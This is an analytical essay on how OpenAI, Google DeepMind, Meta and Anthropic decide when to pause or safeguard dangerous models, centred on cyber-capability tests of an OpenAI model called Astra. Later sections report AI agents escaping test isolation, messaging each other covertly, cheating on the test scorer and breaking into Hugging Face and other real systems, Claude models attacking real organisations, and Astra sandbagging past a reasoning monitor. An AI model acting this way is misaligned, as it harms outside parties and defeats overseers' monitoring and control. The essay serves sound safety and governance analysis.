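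Meta's rule seems to start earlier. If tests indicate that a model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario, Meta says it will "deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated." Taken literally, this means that further training must wait for safeguards, as at OpenAI. But most of the process Meta describes leads up to a decision about deployment. Two executives rate the model before it has any safeguards, and the rating determines what Meta must do before it considers deployment. Meta counts internal use as deployment, so even if the rule covers only deployment, it should apply before staff begin to rely on the model.

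Anthropic relies more on disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report on its released models every three to six months. The report also covers any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of it. Better hacking ability alone would not trigger this rule, although it might raise the risk from a misaligned model enough to do so.

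### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to have the firmest rule about stopping. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, defined levels of ability and the protections required at each, called AI Safety Levels. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. A 2025 version required the stricter protections even to store a model that had passed a threshold, with a separate provision for cases in which Anthropic could not implement them immediately.

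On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which is more demanding. For example, a developer whose model automates AI research should be able to make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hopes to get the industry to follow these recommendations by setting an example and lobbying for regulation, but will not promise to follow them alone.

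Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

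The existence of careless competitors is not enough to support the argument. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and each adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the other two become no more dangerous, the total falls from about 3 per cent to 2. The pause does net harm only if it makes the other two more than 50 per cent more dangerous.

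A pause could make misuse worse if criminals move to a rival with weaker safeguards. It is much less plausible that a pause would make accidents inside the company worse, because a model that Anthropic never trains can't escape from Anthropic's test environment, whatever OpenAI does. The case for dropping the promise is therefore weakest for the dangers that exist before release.

#### The promises that remain

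Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can already argue strongly that it has contained that risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

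If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay seems likely to take effect often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so it is hard to see when the company would have clear evidence of a lasting lead. Strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards will also be hard to get, because much of the detail is secret. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

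"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning that does not include cyber ability. A model qualifies if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI, fitting two years of progress into one. The doubling must plausibly result largely from automation and seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate more than doubles the yearly gain. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the rate it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

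A July 2026 revision narrowed this further. The threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate is not evidence of that.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two judgements are consistent because the earlier one was about a single model, while the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

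METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Meeting the full threshold requires outside review of any report from which Anthropic has removed important information, but doesn't by itself require the company to stop.

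#### What critics object to

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026).

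Other critics object to the strategy behind the decision. Anthropic's theory is that a careful company at the frontier leads the rest of the industry to raise its standards, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei concedes a company can raise standards without being in the lead.

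Anthropic's February decision to abandon its promise to pause is also in tension with Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which claims that other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices because job candidates, customers and journalists care about them. If that is right, competitors might have copied the promise too. They may now copy the decision to abandon it, and they would have a better excuse than Anthropic had, because Anthropic is now one more competitor that makes no such promise.

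The new approach still has some merit. If a company expects to break a promise under pressure, it is better to admit that beforehand. The policy now requires Anthropic to acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the chief executive can't approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. Anthropic can still proceed as easily under these rules, but it is harder to do so quietly.

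#### Six weeks without a promise

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Its policy now also states that the company would "strongly consider" doing so even outside the situations the policy describes.

Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It will also try a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model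 to improve its successors. According to Nolan, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

The delay is good evidence that a company can hold back for safety reasons before training, even if no rule forces it to, and without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic's shares even rose about 7 per cent after the announcement. The delay is weaker evidence that the company would hold back for longer. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in this race, and still describes a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The old promise would have lasted until the protections were ready, with no time limit.

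### One model at three companies

Suppose that Generalist, the invented model that breaks into dozens of browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers unaided, is still in training. Its developer wants to let staff use it for programming next month and release it to customers in three months. It is no better than its predecessor at AI research or at hiding what it does. Under OpenAI's framework, it would count as Critical, and the company would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

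At **Google DeepMind**, training could continue. Generalist would almost certainly set off an alert and then count as having reached the cyber threshold, so the company would have to protect the weights to a standard it considered adequate. Staff could start using the model next month without any safeguards against misuse. The misalignment rules wouldn't require anything for internal use either, because Generalist is not unusually stealthy or good at AI research. Before release, Google DeepMind would need a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. It could give a small group of trusted testers access without the full capability assessment if its governance body accepted the risk.

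**Meta**'s response would depend on which catastrophes Generalist could help cause. Because Generalist can break into industrial controllers, Meta would struggle to deny that it contributes substantially to at least one serious scenario. Meta would then need validated safeguards before staff used the model and, if it follows the wording of its own framework, before further training. If Generalist could break only into game consoles, which are also well defended, Meta would struggle to link it to a catastrophe and might not need to do anything.

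Meta would also assess the risk from its own staff's use of the model and send the authorities a summary where it thought this appropriate. If Generalist were likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than the models in earlier trials, Meta would need a preliminary assessment before trying it with a small share of its users.

**Anthropic's** *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not require a halt, or any safeguard specifically because of Generalist's hacking ability. The company's separate compliance framework would still require it to assess and reduce the cyber risk. If staff came to rely heavily on Generalist and gave it access to sensitive systems, it might meet the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, because a model that can break into well-protected computers has more ways to sabotage its developer. Anthropic would then have to describe the model's abilities and tendencies,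 and the company's monitoring, in a Risk Report.

Anthropic would not have to delay training even with a clear lead over its competitors, because Generalist isn't "highly capable" in Anthropic's sense. This depends heavily on the assumption about AI research, because a real model with Generalist's skills would probably be an excellent programmer and might well speed up that research. Anthropic could also do more than its policy requires, as it has with its Mythos models, which it offers only to organisations that apply for access.

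## How can anyone tell that a model has crossed the line?

Generalist is Critical because the example defines what it can do. The developer of a real model such as GPT-6 Astra has to infer the model's abilities from a limited number of tests, nearly all of them simpler than a real attack.

### From scores to a finding

Before deployment, OpenAI runs its automated tests on any model that could plausibly cross a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. Its rules include agents that only its own staff will use, if they are a substantial advance. If the company forecasts a severe risk during development, it also tests a version from partway through training. OpenAI sets a warning score for each automated test in advance, which it calls an indicative threshold. If a model stays below these scores, the Safety Advisory Group doesn't have to order a deep dive.

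How refusals are scored can change the result. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80 per cent. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63 per cent, but would have scored 90 per cent if every refusal had counted as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure to be deliberately cautious, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI also tests for Critical ability in biology using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses.

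OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it is much easier to establish that a model is Critical than that it isn't. A model that breaks into a browser in a fair test has shown that it can do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have needed more time, better tools or a different prompt.

The system card for Astra gives an indicative threshold for each biology test but mentions none for the cyber tests. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Astra passed thresholds set beforehand or OpenAI decided the scores were high enough after seeing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the model that followed in November, at least separates the cyber tests that informed the Critical assessment from the others.

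### OpenAI's tests of Astra

OpenAI used six automated tests of cyber ability. The table compares Astra with either its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family.

| Test | Task | Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages | 100% | GPT-6 Sol: 81.7% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Exploit 20 V8 flaws made public after Astra's training data ends | 31.5% | GPT-6 Sol: 5.5% |
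| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two browser engines | 85.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 79.1% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working exploits | 42.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code | 99.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 pieces of software like those that help contain OpenAI's models | 10 of 22 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 22 |

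Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix. It gets five attempts, and one complete success earns full marks, though partial progress also counts. Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried.

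The flaws were also public before Astra's training ended, so it may have learned about them from its training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and exploited a different published flaw in the same software.

OpenAI built the internal version to avoid this problem. Astra's score of 31.5 per cent was far below its 100 per cent on the public version, but contamination isn't the only possible reason. With 20 flaws, each is worth 5 percentage points, so 31.5 per cent is presumably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 31.5 per cent chance of exploiting each flaw on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in five would be

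1 − 0.685⁵ ≈ 0.85.

The scoring could therefore account for most of the gap. The same calculation for GPT-6 Sol gives only about 25 per cent, against the 82 per cent it scored on the public version. Contamination or partial credit probably raised that model's score much more.

While attempting the internal set, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. Finding and using these flaws is better evidence for the Critical threshold than the score, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and the test used known ones.

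The most direct evidence comes from tests of Astra by OpenAI's own security experts against widely used, hardened software. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The experts only supervised it for safety and checked its results.

One target was a web browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which it did in another 12 hours. The other target was the kernel, or core, of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and used one to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. An attacker would still need another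 way to get the ordinary account.

### What outside testers found

Irregular ran the only outside tests of cyber ability in Astra's system card. Its largest suite, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone. The browser attack was only a partial success, because Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. The phone flaw let an app alter text messages that it was only supposed to read.

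Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be. Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy ones, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, so the labels don't reliably predict how often a model will succeed. It solved none of the seven Elite challenges. If it could solve those as often as the Hard ones, and the attempts were independent, it would fail all seven only about 3 per cent of the time, so the Elite challenges are probably harder. But a model that could solve one Elite challenge in ten would still fail all seven nearly half the time, so the seven failures are weak evidence that Astra can't break into the best-defended systems.

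Irregular also tested complete attacks with several stages. Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts overall, up from 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at avoiding detection barely improved, from 51 to 52 per cent. A model that is detected about half the time is less dangerous to companies that monitor their networks closely, but many companies do not.

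In August, OpenAI promised that relevant government agencies and safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. The system card includes British government tests of Astra's behaviour and of how easily it could evade monitoring, but no results on cyber ability from the British testers or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British results came on 1 December, three months after release. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), government researchers tested the models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. They reviewed the network's design for security and planted no route in, so a model had to find its own. They also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

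GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The original Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

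### Matching the evidence to the threshold

OpenAI did not publish a word-by-word comparison of these results with its threshold, so the table below provides one. The first six rows cover the zero-day clause, and the last covers the strategy clause.

| Wording | Most direct evidence | What remains to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Nothing |
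| "of all severity levels" | The browser attack led to control of the computer | That Astra can also exploit less serious flaws |
| "hardened real-world" | The official release of a widely used browser | That the browser was hardened enough, given Irregular's results |
| "without human intervention" | Experts gave no ideas or direction | That asking for a second version of the attack doesn't count |
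| "many" | Two hardened products in OpenAI's expert tests, plus less well-defended software | That Astra would succeed against many other hardened products |
| "critical systems" | Browsers, operating systems and databases | That these count, or that Astra could also break into infrastructure |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" | Irregular's scenarios and, later, Zero Energy | That the plans were new and the targets hardened |

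The word "many" requires the biggest inference. OpenAI describes two successes by its expert testers, against targets "including" a browser and a kernel. It doesn't report how many other products they tried, and two successes in two attempts would be much stronger evidence than two in twenty.

Still, it is reasonable to infer that Astra can break into "many" hardened products, as long as "many" doesn't mean "most". If there are a thousand hardened products and Astra can break into only a tenth of them, that is a hundred. The results from Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber also make it unlikely that Astra just happened to be good at the two products OpenAI chose. It succeeded against several kinds of software, although much of it was less well defended.

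Irregular reported seeing no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's browser result. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power. If Irregular's standard is the right one, the expert tests show less than OpenAI suggests. But OpenAI's threshold uses the word "hardened" rather than "fully hardened", and the current release of a major browser is hardened by any ordinary standard.

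Whether Astra broke into "critical systems" depends on what OpenAI means by the term. It did if browsers and operating systems count, but none of the published tests used a power station or a hospital. Such places run ordinary operating systems, but they also use specialised equipment whose source code outsiders rarely have. Astra had the source code in OpenAI's expert tests. Its near-perfect score on SRE-Bench suggests that it could often understand a program without the source code, but understanding a program is only part of attacking it.

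Irregular's scenarios were probably too weak a basis in September for judging the strategy clause, because a model can complete a multi-stage attack without devising a new strategy. Zero Energy is much better evidence, because there was no planted route and each model had to work out its own plan from a general goal. But all twelve runs used the same network, so they show that the models are reliable there without showing that they can break into many kinds of company. Real defenders might also have noticed the models and stopped them.

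A model only needs to meet one clause to cross the line. The case that this model met the zero-day clause was already good on 1 September, and the British tests have since considerably strengthened the overall finding.

### Acting on suspicion

OpenAI began treating Astra as potentially Critical before most of this evidence existed. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The positive finding followed 25 days later.

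Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is an extremely low bar, because if every test result is a lower bound, no test can completely rule out a capability. OpenAI evidently meant that the chance of Astra being Critical had become high enough to justify acting, but it gave no probability and no example of a result that would have reassured it.

How sure a company should be before it tightens controls depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a month of stricter controls costs $200 million, and a month of developing a Critical model without them has an expected cost of $2 billion. The controls are then worthwhile if the model has more than a 10 per cent chance of being Critical. A company that waited until it was 90 per cent sure could be accepting an expected loss of up to $1.8 billion a month to save $200 million.

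Testing a model at full strength is itself dangerous, which is also a practical reason to tighten controls early. A developer that waits for the results runs its most dangerous tests under its weaker controls.

OpenAI has acted on suspicion in other cases. In June 2025, it set out stronger safeguards because its models were approaching High capability in biology. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, the first model it had treated that way. These decisions mainly affected security and release, whereas a suspicion of Critical capability can interrupt training, so a false alarm is more disruptive.

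A precautionary label can also last a long time without anyone finding out whether it is right. In September 2026, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology "precautionarily". Astra had passed three of the four indicative thresholds, but OpenAI thought two of those three tests might no longer be informative, and said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to pay for such studies. OpenAI did settle the question of Astra's cyber ability, probably in part because leaving it open had serious drawbacks.

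Acting on suspicion therefore seems right for Critical capabilities, but OpenAI should say roughly how strong the suspicion has to be. Otherwise, it could stay silent about the next model with similar results, and outsiders would have no standard to hold it to.

### How tests become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. ExploitBench is saturated for Astra. OpenAI has also retired the two tests it used for High cyber capability because its models had become too good at them.

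The AI Security Institute has had the same problem. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of the institute's earlier simulated attacks on a company, although the network had no active defences (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). The institute then built Zero Energy, which it expected to last "for a lot longer" than it did (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

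The institute also measures a cyber "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. A test with room for an eightfold increase in time horizon, or three doublings, would reach its limit in two years at the first rate and 14 months at the second.

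A perfect score on a good test is still evidence of ability, so saturation matters less for concluding that a model has crossed the line. It matters more for tracking progress, because a developer that relies on saturated tests may not notice how much its next model has improved.

### Getting the most out of a model

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser attack, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The AI Security Institute based its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time on runs limited to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and models might have done better with a higher limit.

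Refusals may have affected some of OpenAI's results too. OpenAI says its published scores on the recent V8 flaws reflect Astra as vetted defenders would use it, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In a separate test, that version completed 92 per cent of requests for demonstration exploits, and some of the remaining 8 per cent could have been refusals. OpenAI used a helpful-only version for its biology tests but doesn't mention using one for its cyber tests. Astra's true score may therefore be somewhat above 31.5 per cent.

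Tests can also make an attack too easy. Irregular switched off a browser's sandbox, OpenAI's first browser target lacked some of the usual protections, and Zero Energy had a setup error. OpenAI handled this well by repeating its browser test on the official release. The same check would be useful whenever a surprising success depends on an unusual setup.

### Models that hide their ability

A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether it could detect this by telling Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A second AI system, the monitor, read Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.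 It caught none on a programming test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

Astra did this when instructed to, and there is no evidence that it held back in its cyber tests. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting.

A model can't succeed at a task by sandbagging, so the possibility of sandbagging doesn't weaken the finding that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity. It does weaken findings that a capability falls below a threshold, such as OpenAI's conclusions that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review of the system card, similarly accepts most of the Critical finding but says that some of OpenAI's claims about what Astra can't do are unjustified.

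Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding a way to draw out the hidden ability or by assuming a cautious upper limit on it. Assuming a limit works fairly well for a multiple-choice test, where testers can count every refusal as a correct answer. It is much less useful for exploits, because counting every failed attack as a possible success would make every model Critical.

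### A developer that marks its own work

OpenAI ran most of the cyber tests and judged the results, and it designed several of the tests itself. It also replaced the public grading program for SEC-Bench Pro because it thought the original misjudged some answers. OpenAI reported the problem to the test's maintainer and may well be right, but being able to change the grading gives it some control over the score.

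The conflict of interest mostly made a finding that Astra had crossed the line less likely, because that finding delayed parts of the model's development and release. This makes the finding more credible, although a company may also benefit from the publicity of having built such a powerful model.

A finding that a model is below Critical deserves the most scrutiny, because it spares the developer from adding safeguards. Later in September, OpenAI ruled that GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, were below Critical, so neither needed Astra's safeguards. The scores support this, since GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did worse. But OpenAI reports only automated tests for these two models. The best evidence on Astra came from experts who let it work for days, and models that look safe on short tests are the ones that most need this longer kind of testing.

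Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's strongest evidence because the company has withheld product names and attack details, which is sensible while the flaws may still be unpatched. Irregular provided a partial check before release, but in partnership with OpenAI. The AI Security Institute is more independent, but it published its results three months after Astra became available, when a more capable successor was already on sale.

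## Why require safeguards before anyone outside can use the model?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI differs from most products because a company can endanger the public just by possessing a model or using it internally. A car or a toy mainly endangers the people who use it, so testing it for safety just before release is early enough. METR compares powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strict security long before anyone puts them to use.

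METR argues for safeguards before release because, during development, someone could already steal the model, an insider could misuse it, or the model itself could take harmful actions.

### Three routes to harm

A thief can take the model weights as soon as they exist. If a company finishes training a model in January and adds safeguards only when it releases the model in July, thieves have six months to take it before the safeguards are in place. Many of the safeguards developers add for release, such as request filters and account closures, work only on the developer's own servers, so they don't affect a stolen copy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but a thief can undo much of that with further training. METR adds that the risk of theft is unusually hard to reverse. A company can end the risk from customers by switching off their access, but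 somebody could still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

Theft is the least disputed of these dangers, and even Google DeepMind requires protection against it during development.

Employees could misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. They can often use versions that customers never get, such as ones that rarely refuse requests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes three general differences between internal and external use: companies configure the models differently, give them privileged access and use them for higher-stakes work. Safeguards designed for customers may do little to stop misuse by an employee who has been using the model for months.

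The insider could also be the person who runs the company. METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. A company's own safeguards are a weak defence against its leaders, so this worry is a better argument for outside scrutiny than for technical controls.

The third danger comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. METR warned in January 2025 that agents inside a company might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or try to recruit human supporters, and that some of this could happen during training, too early for a test before release to prevent it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester later spent three weeks inside Anthropic for METR, working out how a malicious Claude model could run a rogue operation there.

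### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of an unreleased model attacking outsiders happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-building test it also used on Astra. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from a research prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype.

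OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It reduced their refusals and left out the filters that stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking. The test also lacked the standard instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI's products receive, and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before a model takes them. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning and used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding work, but not on this test.

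That left isolation as the main protection. OpenAI intended the agents to have no direct internet access and, in most tests, no contact with one another. Both restrictions failed, and agents left messages for each other, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat on the test.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the total and 93 per cent of those the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. In many cases, they went on attacking Hugging Face for days to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

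OpenAI's technical report says that between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process data for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one server, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used other people's accounts on four online services. By 19 July, they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

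Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. The company rebuilt the affected servers and informed the police, but did not yet know whose model had attacked it. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked its first attempts to analyse the attack with AI.

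OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity three days later, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

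The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during a training run. OpenAI later found that complex cheating became more common over one of the runs that produced the prototype, and that training had rewarded some of it. Monitoring during training can therefore stop an attack in progress and also keep a developer from unknowingly training a model to behave in ways that lead to one.

A rule that applied only at release would never have covered this prototype, since it had no release date. After the attack, OpenAI encrypted the prototype and withdrew researchers' access. It also began tightening its controls and paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

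### Would release safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI's technical report claims that the guardrails on its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe." This is weaker than claiming they would have prevented it, and each measure would have worked differently.

The filters would have flagged the test itself, because ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking. With the filters on, OpenAI would have learned little about the models' hacking ability. A developer therefore can't use every release safeguard in every test.

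The standard software and instructions for OpenAI's products look more promising. In later experiments, they reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to those 700, seven would still have joined, though they might have achieved much less without the others.

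The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. In a product, the reviewer can ask the user whether to allow an action. Nobody was supervising each agent in the ExploitGym test, so the reviewer would have had to block the actions itself.

OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may reflect hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for these kinds of behaviour while investigating the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who investigated the 27 June alert let the run continue.

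No outsider has confirmed these claims. Greenblatt notes that the study by METR and Redwood did not cover how well safeguards work, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary.

However, the case for earlier safeguards doesn't depend on whether OpenAI is right. If its product safeguards would have stopped the attack, OpenAI already had a remedy that it wasn't using during development. If not, it needed stronger safeguards at that stage. A developer can remove refusals and filters for a hacking test and still keep the model isolated, monitor its reasoning and block actions against outside systems.

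### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The tests came from Irregular, the security firm that later tested Astra. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models had internet access even though they were told they had none.

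In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. In the sixth, an internal research model that Anthropic didn't plan to release stopped once it identified its target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the attacks.

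In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. But in a later investigation, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added stronger hints that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

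The July report also claimed that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models would have blocked these attacks. The follow-up mostly supports this for the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and an automatic reviewer used in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. But a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also treated the model's claims that it was in a simulation as true.

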